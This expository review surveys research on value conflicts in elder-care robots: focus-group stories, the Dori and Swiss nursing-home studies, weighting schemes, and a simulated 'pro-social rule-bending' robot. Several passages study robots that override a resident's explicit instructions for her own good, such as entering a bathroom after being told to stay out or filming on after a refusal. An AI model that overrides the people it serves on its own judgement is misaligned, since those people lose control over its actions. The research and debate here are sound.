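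Participants disagreed about the robot's records. One older participant saw no point in the robot if it did not inform the nurse, while another found the recording "Big Brother-ish". A professional carer liked that patients could not cheat. Another suggested that Marie and the nurse read the printout together. Draper and Sorell would let the nurse see the records only with Marie's consent, because patients without robots can also mislead their nurses. This treats patients with and without robots alike, but the nurse may end up planning treatment on false information. Reading the printout together, if Marie agrees, seems better than keeping the records secret or reporting them automatically.

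Frank is 89 and prefers the robot to neighbours and carers, whom he finds intrusive. About once a month he uses its screen to talk about fishing with a childhood friend, which cheers him up for days. His daughter worries that the friend, who is older and ill, will die. She wants the robot to encourage Frank to join an online fishing forum. He says he is too old to make new friends, so autonomy conflicts with social connectedness in this case.

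Participants generally favoured coaxing Frank as long as he could still refuse. One suggested that his daughter give him a "taste" of the forum and back off if he disliked it. A participant in France suggested that she pretend to press the wrong button, so that he would see the forum as if by accident.

Draper and Sorell (2014) note in an earlier project report, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, that participants in every type of group seemed to accept that such tricks were a form of persuasion, although moral philosophers usually think that deception undermines autonomy. Some participants may have thought Frank kept his autonomy as long as he made the final decision. Before giving autonomy a high weight because of such answers, a designer should find out whether people think a trick undermines it.

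### Nina and Louis

Nina is 70 and has been irritable since a stroke two years ago. She shouts at her daughter, who now dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to return. She is usually polite to her friends. Someone has programmed her robot to refuse sharp requests until she says please and thank you. She is furious and wants it reprogrammed. In this story, her autonomy and independence conflict with her relationships with the people who look after her.

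Participants generally sided with Nina. They saw the programming as an attempt to change what she was like, and a Dutch professional carer said that nobody should use a robot to change the behaviour of an adult woman. An older participant thought it dreadful to program a machine not to help her. Nina also needs the robot to live alone, so she could be at risk if it refused her requests. Reprogramming it would therefore serve both her autonomy and her safety, so this story can't show whether participants put autonomy or safety first.

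The fourth story does separate them. Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. Recently he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who already bring him food, clean and do his laundry, took turns sitting with him for days and discovered that he plays online poker through the robot and often loses. They have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame, and they want the robot to block the poker site and alert them whenever he falls. Louis says the money is his and he doesn't want them rushing over every time he falls.

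In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help after a fall, whatever Louis wanted. But most of those who proposed a compromise would give him time to get up first. One professional carer suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. Participants mostly supported a default alert that Louis could delay within narrow limits but not switch off. He could choose whom the robot called, as long as it called someone. This resembles the minimum level of protection that would have overruled Karl in Misselhorn's design.

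Many participants sided with Louis on poker, though some of them worried about debt. Others argued that the robot should not provide access to the site, because a nurse would not suggest poker to a patient. Louis could still gamble some other way.

Draper and Sorell found that participants treated the robot as a carer when they wanted it to report a fall, as a health professional when they wanted it to stay out of gambling, and as a servant or machine when they wanted it to obey Nina. They chose whichever role supported their conclusion. A scenario that calls the robot a "nurse" or a "helper" could therefore influence people's answers, so anyone collecting value profiles should describe the robot neutrally or vary the description deliberately.

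### Compromise instead of a winner

Participants mostly treated the stories as practical disagreements to settle between people. Older participants looked for compromises in which everyone gave something up, and if they found none, they tended to let the older person decide. Informal carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Formal carers talked about negotiation and were less willing to concede. Later studies compare such groups more directly.

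Negotiation also depends on who is able to refuse the terms. One professional carer imagined telling Louis that staff could not support him at home unless he accepted the fall alert. If he agreed, that would show that he wanted to stay at home, but not that he valued safety above privacy.

The preference for compromise exposes a weakness in scenarios with only two options. Suppose Louis's story offers "alert the family at once" and "never alert anyone". A person who wants a delay of twenty minutes reluctantly chooses the first option, and a person who wants forty minutes reluctantly chooses the second. Software would infer that they rank safety and autonomy in opposite orders, though their preferences differ by only twenty minutes. If the scenario offered delays of ten, twenty, forty and sixty minutes, their answers would be next to each other.

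The delay also removes much of the original conflict. With an immediate alert, Louis's family would get about fifty calls a year, most of them for falls he could manage. A ten-minute delay would prevent many of those calls but add ten minutes to the wait after a serious fall. Someone still has to choose the length of the delay, and participants said only that help should come before Louis suffered harm. Compromise therefore still requires weights, but how long the robot should wait is an easier question than which value should take priority, and closer to what an engineer needs.

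Some compromises only come up when people explain their thinking. A designer could anticipate the compromise of a later walk for Marie, but probably not the one involving the cat. It would make sense to hold open discussions first, then turn the suggestions into answer options and add "none of these" with space for a reason.

Participants doubted that a robot could negotiate. They thought someone would have to explain things to Marie and encourage her. Some saw an advantage in a robot's ability to keep asking indefinitely, but wearing her down would be coercion. Draper and Sorell hold that persuasion has to address the person's reasons. For example, offering an arm addresses a fear of tripping, but offering to get wet with someone doesn't address their dislike of walking in the rain. The robot would therefore need to know why Marie refuses, as well as how she weighs health against autonomy.

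The discussions took place when Care-O-bot could barely hold a conversation. Companion dolls such as Hyodol now use language models, so a robot might be able to ask Marie for her reasons and respond to them. A robot that speaks fluently can also keep arguing all day, which makes the worry about wearing her down more serious.

### Agreeing the rules in advance

Some participants settled a conflict by assuming that the user had accepted the robot on certain terms. They thought that if Marie had agreed to a robot that would encourage her to walk, she should pay some attention to it. Draper and Sorell build on this idea by proposing an individual agreement with each user. The provider would explain what the robot can do, ask which functions the user wants and describe how to refuse them later. The user could have a trial period with the robot and another without it. She could normally prevent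 particular people from seeing the data. If she repeatedly ignored the agreement, the provider would discuss the evidence with her and might take the robot away.

Such an agreement can directly specify the robot's settings, including how long it waits before sending an alert, whom it calls and how many reminders it gives. Like Karl's instruction to ring his brother, the agreement covers only situations that people can foresee, but relatives and staff help to set its terms.

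The consequences of refusing also matter. Draper and Sorell compare the robot to a car that comes with an obligation to give the neighbours lifts, but a person can usually manage without the car. One informal carer wanted users to sign a statement that they were accepting the robot instead of going into a care home. An older participant thought Marie should cooperate because nobody had threatened her with a care home. A signature given under the carer's arrangement would be weak evidence of which of the robot's functions the person wants.

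### A fourth party in the care relationship

Jenkins and Draper call the older person, the informal carers and the formal carers a "care triad", which the robot joins as a fourth member. These people's interests can conflict before the robot arrives. For example, a relative might give an older man a drink to stop him complaining, while a nurse has to deal with the effect on his health. If the robot reports the drink to the nurse, it strengthens the nurse's position against the relative.

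Someone must also have authority over the settings. Participants largely thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should have consulted medical staff before taking away his sticks. In all three kinds of group, some wanted his sons to handle the dispute, although in the story the daughters-in-law provide the food and do the cleaning and laundry. Their reasons included that the sons were direct relatives, that a son could more easily pick up his naked father after a fall in the shower, and that Louis would listen to his sons. A robot that gave control to blood relatives would follow this view but could exclude the people doing most of the work.

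Monitoring affects carers as well. A Dutch professional carer feared that someone could program the robot "to turn against me". Jenkins and Draper think that using a robot to detect neglect or abuse can be legitimate, but warn that this may undermine the older person's trust in a carer. Relatives lose information they used to have if the robot takes over their job of noting how often Marie gets up and reports only to the nurse. They may resent this and do less for her.

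Older participants were the most willing to let the robot monitor their health and inform professionals, which surprised Jenkins and Draper. Some older people still called this unethical, and participants were more reluctant to share health data with relatives. Someone might therefore accept the robot sending a blood pressure reading to a doctor but find it intrusive if the robot sent the same reading to a daughter-in-law. The privacy score in the formula for inferring weights has to depend on who receives the information, so each scenario needs to specify the recipient.

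Unlike Misselhorn, Jenkins and Draper would sometimes let a carer's interest prevail, for instance when Louis's gambling could leave his family with debts. They consider the gambling a relatively trivial interest, but Louis enjoys his evening poker and may disagree. According to Draper and Sorell, the informal carers themselves took a narrower view and counted only interests directly connected with the care they gave. That seems a better rule for a robot, which would then take into account the days that the daughters-in-law spent at Louis's bedside but not their hopes of an inheritance.

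If the robot is adjustable, someone must still decide who should adjust it. Jenkins and Draper point out that a domineering relative could take control through the same settings that let the robot suit different users.

### From a group to one person's ranking

Draper and Sorell conclude that their list of values needs no significant revision and that participants tended to put autonomy above everything except safety from serious harm. The evidence for the list is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because they wrote the stories to bring out conflicts among the six values and then searched the transcripts for those values. Other stories, such as one about a robot that expresses affection, might have brought out different values. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, also used focus groups to check a list of values, but with ethics experts.

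The finding about safety comes mainly from Louis's story, in which he lay on the floor for hours, became ill and created more work for his family. Participants might have supported his wishes more if he had always got up within five minutes. Changing one detail at a time would show how much harm it takes before people overrule him.

Draper and Sorell deliberately gave no counts, so a "predominant" view could be anything from a narrow majority to near agreement. The 123 people could have given 492 individual judgements on the four stories, but the discussions did not produce them in a form that software could use. People in a group also respond to one another, so an older man who wants no alert may keep quiet after three others have described lying on a kitchen floor.

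Participants were also deciding for Louis and Marie rather than for themselves, and someone who wants Louis's robot to call for help may still refuse the same setting at home. Most participants came from the project's existing panels, so they may have been more interested in robots than other people their age. Carers expected older people to have trouble accepting a robot, but the older participants did not question its presence and talked about how it should behave, so a relative's guess is a poor substitute for asking the person.

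A short private questionnaire before and after each discussion would have added the missing individual answers. Participants could have chosen one delay for Louis's alert and another for their own, and comparing their answers from before and after would have shown how far they had changed their minds.

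## Where carers, clinicians and residents differ

Draper and Sorell reported the prevailing view in their discussion groups, but not what each participant thought. Two later studies also collected individual answers, which makes it easier to see how people in different roles judge the same robot. In one, care professionals in South Korea answered questions about a robot for the home. The other took place in a Swiss nursing home and included residents.

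### A camera in the bathroom

*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes Dori, a prototype for frail older people who live at home. (This is a different team from the one that weighted the social values of care robots.) Dori looks like a teddy bear on a wheeled base and has a camera, a touchscreen and a medicine dispenser. The team questioned 22 care workers, with an average of seven years' experience, and 25 nurses and other medical staff, with an average of nearly fourteen. Participants saw photos and videos of existing care robots, chose services for Dori in a phone survey and discussed them in groups. In a second round of surveys and discussions, they considered two dilemmas.

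In one dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can watch him, but he doesn't want it to watch while he undresses. Participants answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The p-value is the chance of a gap between two groups at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Question | Care workers | Medical staff | p-value |
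|---|---|---|---|
| Does observation harm dignity (1), or is it treatment (7)? | 6.05 | 4.88 | 0.036 |
| Does filming harm dignity (1) or not (7)? | 5.23 | 3.96 | 0.054 |
| May older people or their guardians change the privacy settings? (1 = no, 7 = yes) | 4.86 | 5.08 | 0.741 |
| If the person asks the robot to stop filming, should it continue (1) or stop at once (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 | 0.018 |
| Which matters more, privacy (1) or detecting falls (7)? | 6.41 | 5.48 | 0.046 |
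| Is telling the family about bowel movements and health a serious intrusion (1) or none (7)? | 5.82 | 4.72 | 0.047 |

The care workers favoured monitoring more on all five questions about it. The widest gap was over whether the robot should stop filming as soon as the older person asks. Kim and colleagues suggest that care workers see observation as part of their job, like giving medicine or keeping records. None of the p-values is very small, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single gap. However, the same people answered all five questions, so the results are not independent.

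It is hard to tell what the two groups disagreed about. Someone who answers 7 on filming may think it does no harm to dignity, or that the gain in safety justifies the harm. In the formula for inferring weights, the groups may differ in the score they give filming on dignity or in the weight they give dignity. Asking older people how filming makes them feel would help determine the score, but Kim and colleagues questioned no older people and assumed that an older person's goals matched the family's. That assumption seems not to hold for Louis, whose daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks.

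People within each group also disagreed with one another, which the averages don't show. The figures that Kim and colleagues label as standard deviations go up to 6.24, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, but they fit the test results if they are variances. The care workers' answers about stopping the filming would then have a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with 2.0 if equal numbers had chosen each of the seven points. So many care workers probably felt strongly one way or the other, even though their average answer, 3.82, was only mildly against stopping.

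### Refused medicine

In the other dilemma, Mr K gets very sleepy whenever he takes his lunchtime medicine, so one day he ignores Dori's reminders. Care workers and medical staff gave almost the same answers. Both groups leaned against having the robot stop as soon as he refuses (3.09 and 3.20, respectively) and towards having it stop after about three reminders (4.82 and 4.80). Many participants said the robot should offer the medicine at least three times, then record the refusal and tell medical staff or a guardian. Following this advice, Dori stops after three prompts and sends a record to the family and medical staff.

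The agreement is real, but it only weakly supports setting the number of reminders at three. The care workers' answers about three reminders varied more than their answers to any other question about the dilemmas, and their average was only 0.8 above the midpoint. Unlike the Andersons' robot, a robot with a fixed number of reminders also doesn't adjust for how much each drug matters. None of the questions concerned sleepiness, which was Mr K's reason for refusing. A doctor who knew about it might change the dose or the time of day, so the robot should include it in its report.

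### From stored images to joint positions

The disagreement over filming led Kim and colleagues to change what the camera data contains. Google's MediaPipe Pose software finds 33 points on the body in each image, and Dori uses 17 of them. If a point moves far enough from its average position in the previous four images, Dori estimates the person's posture in three dimensions. The user or family can set Dori to record only events, such as a fall or a dose taken, without saving any pictures.

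Kim and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sudden fall, in which the hip angle changed quite differently from when someone sat down. A person who slumps slowly to the floor might look more like someone sitting down, so the demonstration gives little indication of how many falls Dori would miss. The team had yet to run a long-term trial in older people's homes.

Tracking only joint positions is a good compromise for someone who fears that a relative or a hacker will see the pictures. It may not satisfy Mr A, because the camera still has to point at him while he undresses. Kim and colleagues don't report asking anyone whether joint tracking would change their answer.

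Where the groups disagreed, the designers sided with the care workers, because Dori takes over part of their work. If a user says "turn off the camera", Dori explains why it is filming and asks again, and it stops only after another "no". During a task for a caregiver, it may ask up to three times. Kim and colleagues modelled this on a pain pump that lets patients request more of a drug while software limits the dose and the hospital monitors its use. But the pump's limit depends on which doses are dangerous, while the designers took the three requests, and so the number of times Mr A has to say no, from professionals' survey answers about Mr K's medicine.

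### Escorting residents to therapy

The Swiss study compared values across tasks as well as roles. Zhong and Schmiedel recruited 23 people at one nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they first asked what mattered in each of the planned robot's six tasks, both as staff do it now and as a robot might do it. They then presented 14 value cards and asked participants to choose three for each task. They also held two 90-minute group sessions, including one in which residents watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the escort task.

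Zhong and Schmiedel don't publish how often people picked each card for each task, but their account of the interviews links values to tasks.

| Task | Values that came up | What people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the assignment | Efficiency | The robot reads the appointment calendar itself |
| Find the resident | Safety, privacy, calmness | It signals when overtaking people and knocks before entering a room |
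| Remind the resident | Autonomy, care, empathy | It encourages the resident but accepts a refusal |
| Guide the resident | Safety, competence | It matches the resident's pace, offers support and calls for help |
| Keep in contact on the way | Curiosity, individuality, privacy | It talks about the resident's interests without revealing private matters |
| Hand over at the therapy room | Collaboration, trust | It passes on how the resident is |

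Cards help people who would struggle to name a value unprompted. But picking three values from 14 ranks only 33 of the 91 possible pairs, those between a chosen value and one of the 11 others. It doesn't rank the three chosen values against each other.

The cards also left out individuality, meaning attention to each person's needs and preferences, although it was the value participants mentioned second most often in Zhong and Schmiedel's count. They found it because they also analysed the answers to their open questions.

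Competence came first in that count, trust and safety came just after individuality, and autonomy was much further down. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout the escort. Every group agreed that autonomy should prevail when a resident refused, so a robot that used the counts as weights would get this case wrong. Using them as weights would also give staff the most influence, since 13 of the 23 participants were caregivers or therapists.

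### What the groups wanted from the robot

Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant person before accepting a refusal. One therapist said staff always try at least twice, and doubted a robot could tell when another attempt was worthwhile. Residents thought respect included accepting their decisions, while two relatives thought a respectful robot should also show some authority. These wishes are nearly opposite, but a designer who only counted the cards would mistake them for agreement.

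Residents also differed from one another. One was happy for the robot to knock and come in, but another wanted it to ask permission first. Some wanted to return from therapy alone. One of them did not want to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to "burden" it too much. The wish not to burden the robot, like Ruth's neighbour's wish not to be a bother, may not reflect a high weight for autonomy. A caregiver objected that some residents can't judge the danger of walking back alone, and that safety comes first for them.

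Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot explain the benefits of therapy, or negotiate about the walk back, then accept the resident's decision and notify staff. This prevents the robot from overruling anyone, which seems right, but it leaves a nurse to resolve the conflict. If a nurse walks the resident back every time, her decision has little effect.

Residents were generally willing to let the robot use their hobbies or former jobs in conversation, but all the relatives opposed giving it information about the family. To protect privacy, Zhong and Schmiedel also suggest that the robot talk about current events, let the resident raise personal topics and avoid sensitive ones. It would ask for the resident's consent before telling staff that she was unwell.

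This last proposal fits awkwardly with the others. The robot would report a resident's refusal of therapy with or without her permission, but it would need her permission to report that she felt ill, which is usually more urgent. The proposal would also need an exception for residents too ill to answer.

Zhong and Schmiedel consider calmness and collaboration under-researched, and neither is among Draper and Sorell's six values. In this nursing home, calmness meant a robot that does one thing at a time, gives residents time and notices when someone doesn't feel like talking. Calmness is partly a matter of safety, because a sudden fright can endanger a frail person. A designer could build in much of it by setting a maximum approach speed or a minimum pause before the robot repeats a question. But calmness can conflict with efficiency, since a robot that waits while one resident looks for her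 shoes may fetch the next resident late.

Collaboration mattered mainly to staff. They wanted the robot to tell them when it could not find a resident or when someone refused therapy, and to carry reports between caregivers and therapists. Caregivers also expected to help the robot, for example by dressing a resident who wasn't ready. Because collaboration concerns the work of the people around a resident, a profile based only on the resident's own choices would probably miss it.

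The robot does not yet act on any of these findings. *Design of a Robotic Therapy Companion from a Value-Sensitive and Technical Perspective* (Zhong, Gachnang and Schmiedel, 2024) outlines only a concept for building values into the robot's control system.

### One ranking or several

These interviews are evidence against giving a robot a fixed ranking of values, even one tailored to each resident. Suppose a resident gives autonomy a weight of 0.6 and health a weight of 0.4. She refuses therapy, and pressing her would score +1 on health and −1 on autonomy. The total is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the robot should accept her refusal. Another day she feels dizzy after therapy and wants to walk back alone. Accompanying her again scores −1 on autonomy, but it scores +2 on health because a fall would do more harm than a missed session. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the robot should accompany her.

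As with Vera, a ranking alone can't produce both answers, but one set of weights can, because the scores reflect what is at stake. So people's weights may stay the same even when their priorities change from task to task. Testing this would require changing the task while keeping the stakes equal, which neither study did.

Collecting separate weights for every task would also take a long time, since comparing all 91 pairs of values for each of the six tasks would take 546 questions. It seems better to start with one set of weights for each resident, score the actions separately for each task, and add an exception when the resident's corrections show that the weights don't fit. Even then, the software may not follow the weights. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten AI models used to plan robots' actions and found that they chose wrongly about 80% of the time when told to prioritise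 a value that conflicted with their usual preferences.

Better scores can't remove every disagreement between people in different roles. The Korean professionals all considered the same case, Mr A in the bathroom. Even a perfect profile of Mr A would not determine whether the robot should follow him, a care worker or a nurse.

### Whose ranking counts in a shared building

Misselhorn avoids this question by giving each robot a single user, but a nursing home can't. Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*, would give precedence to older people. They draw on interviews with 60 older people, relatives and professional carers, which revealed conflicting values between groups, within groups and within individuals. One professional carer wanted technology to take over daily measurements such as blood sugar because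 they take up time, but an older person feared losing "the few contacts you still have with a human being".

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe help to explain this disagreement by distinguishing goal-directed activities, which are done for their result, from practice-oriented activities, whose point lies largely in doing them. The carer treats the measurement as goal-directed and so thinks a machine can do it just as well, but for the older person it is also a visit.

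Felber and colleagues accept that some values have no common unit of measurement, so argument may not settle which should come first. They propose that people then commit to a reason of their own, which philosophers call a voluntarist reason. If people commit to different reasons, Felber and colleagues think it reasonable to put the older person's values first, because the technology is mainly meant for older people. They also cite research showing that economic values tend to take priority when they conflict with others, so without an explicit rule the robot may follow the priorities of whoever pays for it.

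One argument against giving the resident precedence is that her choices affect other people. Staff who have to search for a missing resident have less time for everyone else. Carers also have an interest in how the robot changes their jobs, and Voinea and Wangmo argue in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* that designers should make robots that help keep care work meaningful. In addition, many nursing home residents have dementia and may be unable to state a ranking. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* mentions no earlier literature review of what the people involved in this surveillance value, so designers have little evidence to work from.

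The robot could instead weigh everyone's reasons. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work for a robot that tests older people for frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it and the older person may not. Each reason has a score between 0 and 1, and the robot balances the reasons for and against repeating. In one example, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating, and the older person gives one against, that she is short of time. All three score 0.5. Repeating gets a strength of 0.6 and the alternative gets 0.4. When she then loses her balance, the robot adds the risk of a fall as a further reason. The strengths change to 0.495 and 0.505, and the robot decides not to repeat the tests.

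This method shows which reasons decided the outcome, but it favours whoever gives more of them. Before the loss of balance, raising the older person's only reason to the maximum score of 1 would have produced just a tie, so however strongly she felt, she could not have outweighed two moderate reasons from the caregiver. Civit and colleagues also warn that scoring a caregiver's arguments higher because of their expertise could reduce the older person's autonomy. They have tried the method only on this case, through calculations.

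Carers' expertise would be more useful for estimating risks. As with Karl's irregular heartbeat, the robot could use a nurse's estimate of how likely a dizzy person is to fall without changing the resident's weights.

A resident's ranking of values should take precedence in decisions that mostly affect her, such as whether the robot knocks or asks permission, and how often it reminds her about therapy. It should not take precedence in decisions that also concern other people, such as whether the robot may talk about her daughter's divorce, whether it films in a corridor her neighbours use, or who gets it when two therapy sessions start at the same time.

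## A robot whose character can be adjusted

Standards of proper behaviour for care robots vary between countries and care homes, and designing a new robot for each home would be difficult. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur, computer scientists at University College Dublin, propose a single robot with settings for how much it favours a resident's autonomy, how much it favours her well-being, and how much risk it accepts. They call these settings the robot's character. Most of their tests have been simulations.

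### Seven tests for a care robot

Vera and Karl answered scenarios so that a robot could learn their priorities. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, instead use scenarios to find out what priorities a robot already has. They wrote seven scenarios, drawing on earlier research and on informal conversations with care workers, older patients and relatives. Three involve a telepresence robot, which has a screen and camera and which a caller can drive around the building remotely.

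| Conflict | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privacy against autonomy | A caller steers the robot into a lounge where some residents don't want outsiders to see them |
| Privacy against autonomy | The resident receiving the call is visiting a bedridden neighbour who doesn't want to be on camera |
| Privacy against autonomy | The resident is happy to take the call in her own bedroom, but she has a visitor |
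| Privacy against well-being | A monitoring robot's resident goes into a bedridden neighbour's room |
| Privacy against well-being | A robot watches a sleeping resident from across the room, because she refuses close filming, and detects movements it can't interpret |
| Autonomy against well-being | A resident tells her monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom |
| Autonomy against well-being | A resident does not take her medicine after a reminder |

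In the bathroom scenario, the robot normally follows the resident everywhere, and she doesn't mind it coming in while she brushes her teeth. This time she tells it to stay out. It can go in anyway, or wait until she comes out, however long that takes. A more sophisticated robot would wait for as long as she usually needs, plus a margin, then check on her and alert a care worker if something was wrong. If she has fallen before or her memory is poor, the margin should be smaller. If its battery is low, the robot could also recharge while she is inside, but she might fall while it is at the charging station.

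In the scenario with the bedridden neighbour, a robot that puts privacy first stays in the corridor for hours, while one that puts well-being first follows its resident in and films the neighbour in bed. The robot could compromise by waiting for the length of an average visit. It could also call a care worker, which protects both people but takes the worker away from someone who may need help more. How long the worker would take to arrive also matters.

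Ramanayake and Nallur want a care home to see how a robot responds to the scenarios and compare that with its own policies before buying it. They don't say which responses are right. A home that uses telepresence for doctors' visits might put the caller first, for example, while one that uses it for family calls might put the other residents' privacy first. They also warn that handling all seven scenarios would not make a robot ethical, and that developers might use the list to avoid wider responsibilities. Even so, a manufacturer that has to state what its robot does outside the bathroom door has to choose that behaviour deliberately.

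The bathroom scenario is classed as a conflict between autonomy and well-being because the resident has given an instruction. Most people would say her privacy is at stake as well. But the simulated robot has no score for privacy, so walking in on her undressed counts the same as ignoring any other instruction.

### Bending a rule for someone's benefit

A robot that always obeyed an instruction to stay out of the bathroom would leave a resident lying on the floor. Human carers would break the rule and go in. The researcher Elizabeth Morrison studied such behaviour in workplaces and called it pro-social rule breaking, which means deliberately breaking a rule to benefit someone else. *Immune Moral Models* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) proposes giving machines a similar ability, which Ramanayake and Nallur later call pro-social rule bending.

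Designers could instead write exceptions into the rule. Ramanayake and colleagues consider a robot that, like the one watching the woman in the armchair, can't tell whether an older patient is asleep or unconscious. Its privacy rule could lapse after ten minutes without movement, but they object that designers can't foresee every situation that calls for an exception. They also see a benefit in letting the robot challenge its rules, because a rule it keeps trying to override probably needs rewriting.

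The researchers surveyed 156 people (average age 33) to find out when people break rules to benefit others. Participants imagined volunteering at a Covid-19 vaccination centre. The official schedule gave the doses to people at risk, but the volunteer could divert some to celebrities who would persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. Each participant saw one of three versions, which differed in how much danger the people on the schedule would face if they had to wait.

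| Average answer | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of scheduled people they would make wait | 50% | 35% | 22% |
| Smallest share of people the celebrities must convince | 44% | 43% | 33% |
| Score for willingness to break the rule | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

People were less willing to break the rule when doing so was more dangerous. The differences in the second row were not statistically significant. Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that a machine should break a rule only when the harm is low and the benefit is high.

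The survey is weak evidence about care robots. Its first two questions accepted only numbers from 1 to 100, so respondents could not refuse to make anyone wait, and the averages partly reflect that. The dilemma also harms one group to benefit another, whereas in the bathroom the same woman suffers the intrusion and gets the help. People may be more or less willing to overrule someone when it is for her own good, and the survey can't show which.

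### Outside the bathroom door

In 2023, Ramanayake and Nallur tested the first robot built on this idea in a simulation of the bathroom scenario. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* places a virtual resident and robot on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. One rule forbids the robot to enter a room after the resident has told it to stay out. Another forbids it to recharge while its battery is above 25%.

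The robot also stores cases, each recording a situation, an action, an expert's opinion of whether the action is acceptable, and the intention behind it. An experienced elder-care practitioner checked these cases. In a new situation, the software finds the three most similar cases and takes a weighted vote. Each case's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the new situation, up to a maximum of 5. If the closest case, at a distance of 0.1, supports going in, and the other two, at 0.4 and 0.5, oppose it, the closest gets a weight of 5 and the others get 2.5 and 2, so the robot treats going in as acceptable. A single judgement by the practitioner can therefore determine the result if its case is similar enough to the new situation.

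The character settings run from 1 to 10 and determine how good or bad an action's scores must be before the robot may bend a rule. In this simulation, well-being was set to 9, and autonomy and availability (keeping the battery charged) to 3. According to a later version of *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), the robot favours bending a rule only when the expert opinion and its character both go against the rule.

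Requiring both is a sensible precaution. If the robot relied only on the case store, a judgement about one resident could override the instructions of another who only seems similar. A robot that strongly favours well-being might also follow a resident in every time if nothing but its settings guided it. In one test with a nearly empty battery, the case store recommended recharging from step 13 of the simulation, but the settings delayed this until step 26 so that the robot stayed near the resident longer.

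Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that only follows the rules and a utilitarian one that adds up the scores. Each simulation step lasts 30 seconds, and the resident's bathroom visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes.

| What happens | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
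| She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| She comes out after 20 minutes, unharmed | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| She has had three emergencies before | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

Step 43 is about 15 minutes after she entered, which is the average visit plus one standard deviation. The rule-bending robot is the only one that would find her in reasonable time. It also walks in on her when she is merely slow, and Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that this violates her autonomy for no gain. Because a robot can't see through the door, any that comes quickly in an emergency will sometimes intrude needlessly.

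The utilitarian robot's delay of more than two hours looks like a strong argument against adding up scores, but it results from the scores themselves. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores +1 and disobeying scores −0.7. For well-being, going to check on the resident scores +0.7, and waiting scores:

W = 2 / (1 + e^(h(1 − t)(T − L)/2)) − 1, where t = 1 / (1 + e^(p − 2))

- T is the number of steps since the robot last saw her.
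- L is the average visit plus one standard deviation, here 30 steps.
- h is her health score, from 0 to 1, and is 1 in the normal case.
- p is the number of emergencies she has had.

If she is healthy and has had no emergencies, W starts at about 0.7, reaches 0 after 15 minutes and then falls towards −1. Checking on her therefore scores −0.7 + 0.7 = 0. Waiting scores 1 + W, which is always above 0 because W never reaches −1. The battery adds the same amount to both scores. By these figures, the utilitarian robot should never go in. It goes in after two hours, probably only because the difference between the scores has become too small for the software to register.

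The utilitarian robot gave well-being and autonomy equal weight, while the rule-bending robot's settings favoured well-being by 9 to 3. If the utilitarian robot had also counted well-being three times as much as autonomy, checking would have scored −0.7 + 2.1 = 1.4 and waiting 1 + 3W. It would have chosen to go in after about 13 minutes, slightly sooner than the rule-bending robot. The comparison therefore shows only that equal weights work badly with these scores, not that bending rules works better than weighing values.

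The formula also treats past emergencies oddly. After ten minutes without seeing the resident, the robot gives waiting a well-being score of 0.29 if she has had no emergencies and 0.95 if she has had three. Past emergencies make the score fall faster after 15 minutes, but before then they raise it when they should lower it. The rule-bending robot still went in earlier for this resident, presumably because of the case store. Ramanayake and Nallur say they made the functions for the simulator and that a real robot would need more accurate ones.

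### A missed dose, step by step

The 2024 simulation switches to the medicine scenario and varies the robot's character. The resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can record this in its log, alert a care worker or remind her again.

The robot first checks the options against two fixed rules. It must obey the resident's instructions, and it must alert a care worker if the resident has acknowledged a reminder but not taken the medicine.

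The robot then scores each option on autonomy and well-being. The autonomy score is highest when the robot does what she has told it to. Logging the missed dose has a positive score because it leaves the decision with her. Disobeying her and alerting a care worker score equally badly. After the first reminder, each further one lowers the autonomy score by more than the last.

The well-being score is a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that spreads probability over a range of outcomes. The curve shifts towards worse outcomes if the medicine is important or the resident has already missed several doses. Each further reminder adds the same amount to well-being, but the fifth harms the resident's autonomy more than the second, which discourages the robot from nagging.

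Next, the software consults the case store, which holds the judgements of an experienced practitioner. If the practitioner's opinion agrees with the rules, the robot follows the rules. If they disagree, the robot's choice depends on its character settings. The higher the setting for a value, the lower the score an action needs on that value for the robot to bend a rule. A higher risk setting lets the robot accept more risk. The robot bends the rule if the action passes these tests and follows it otherwise. It can explain the decision by citing the situation, the rules and the practitioner's opinion.

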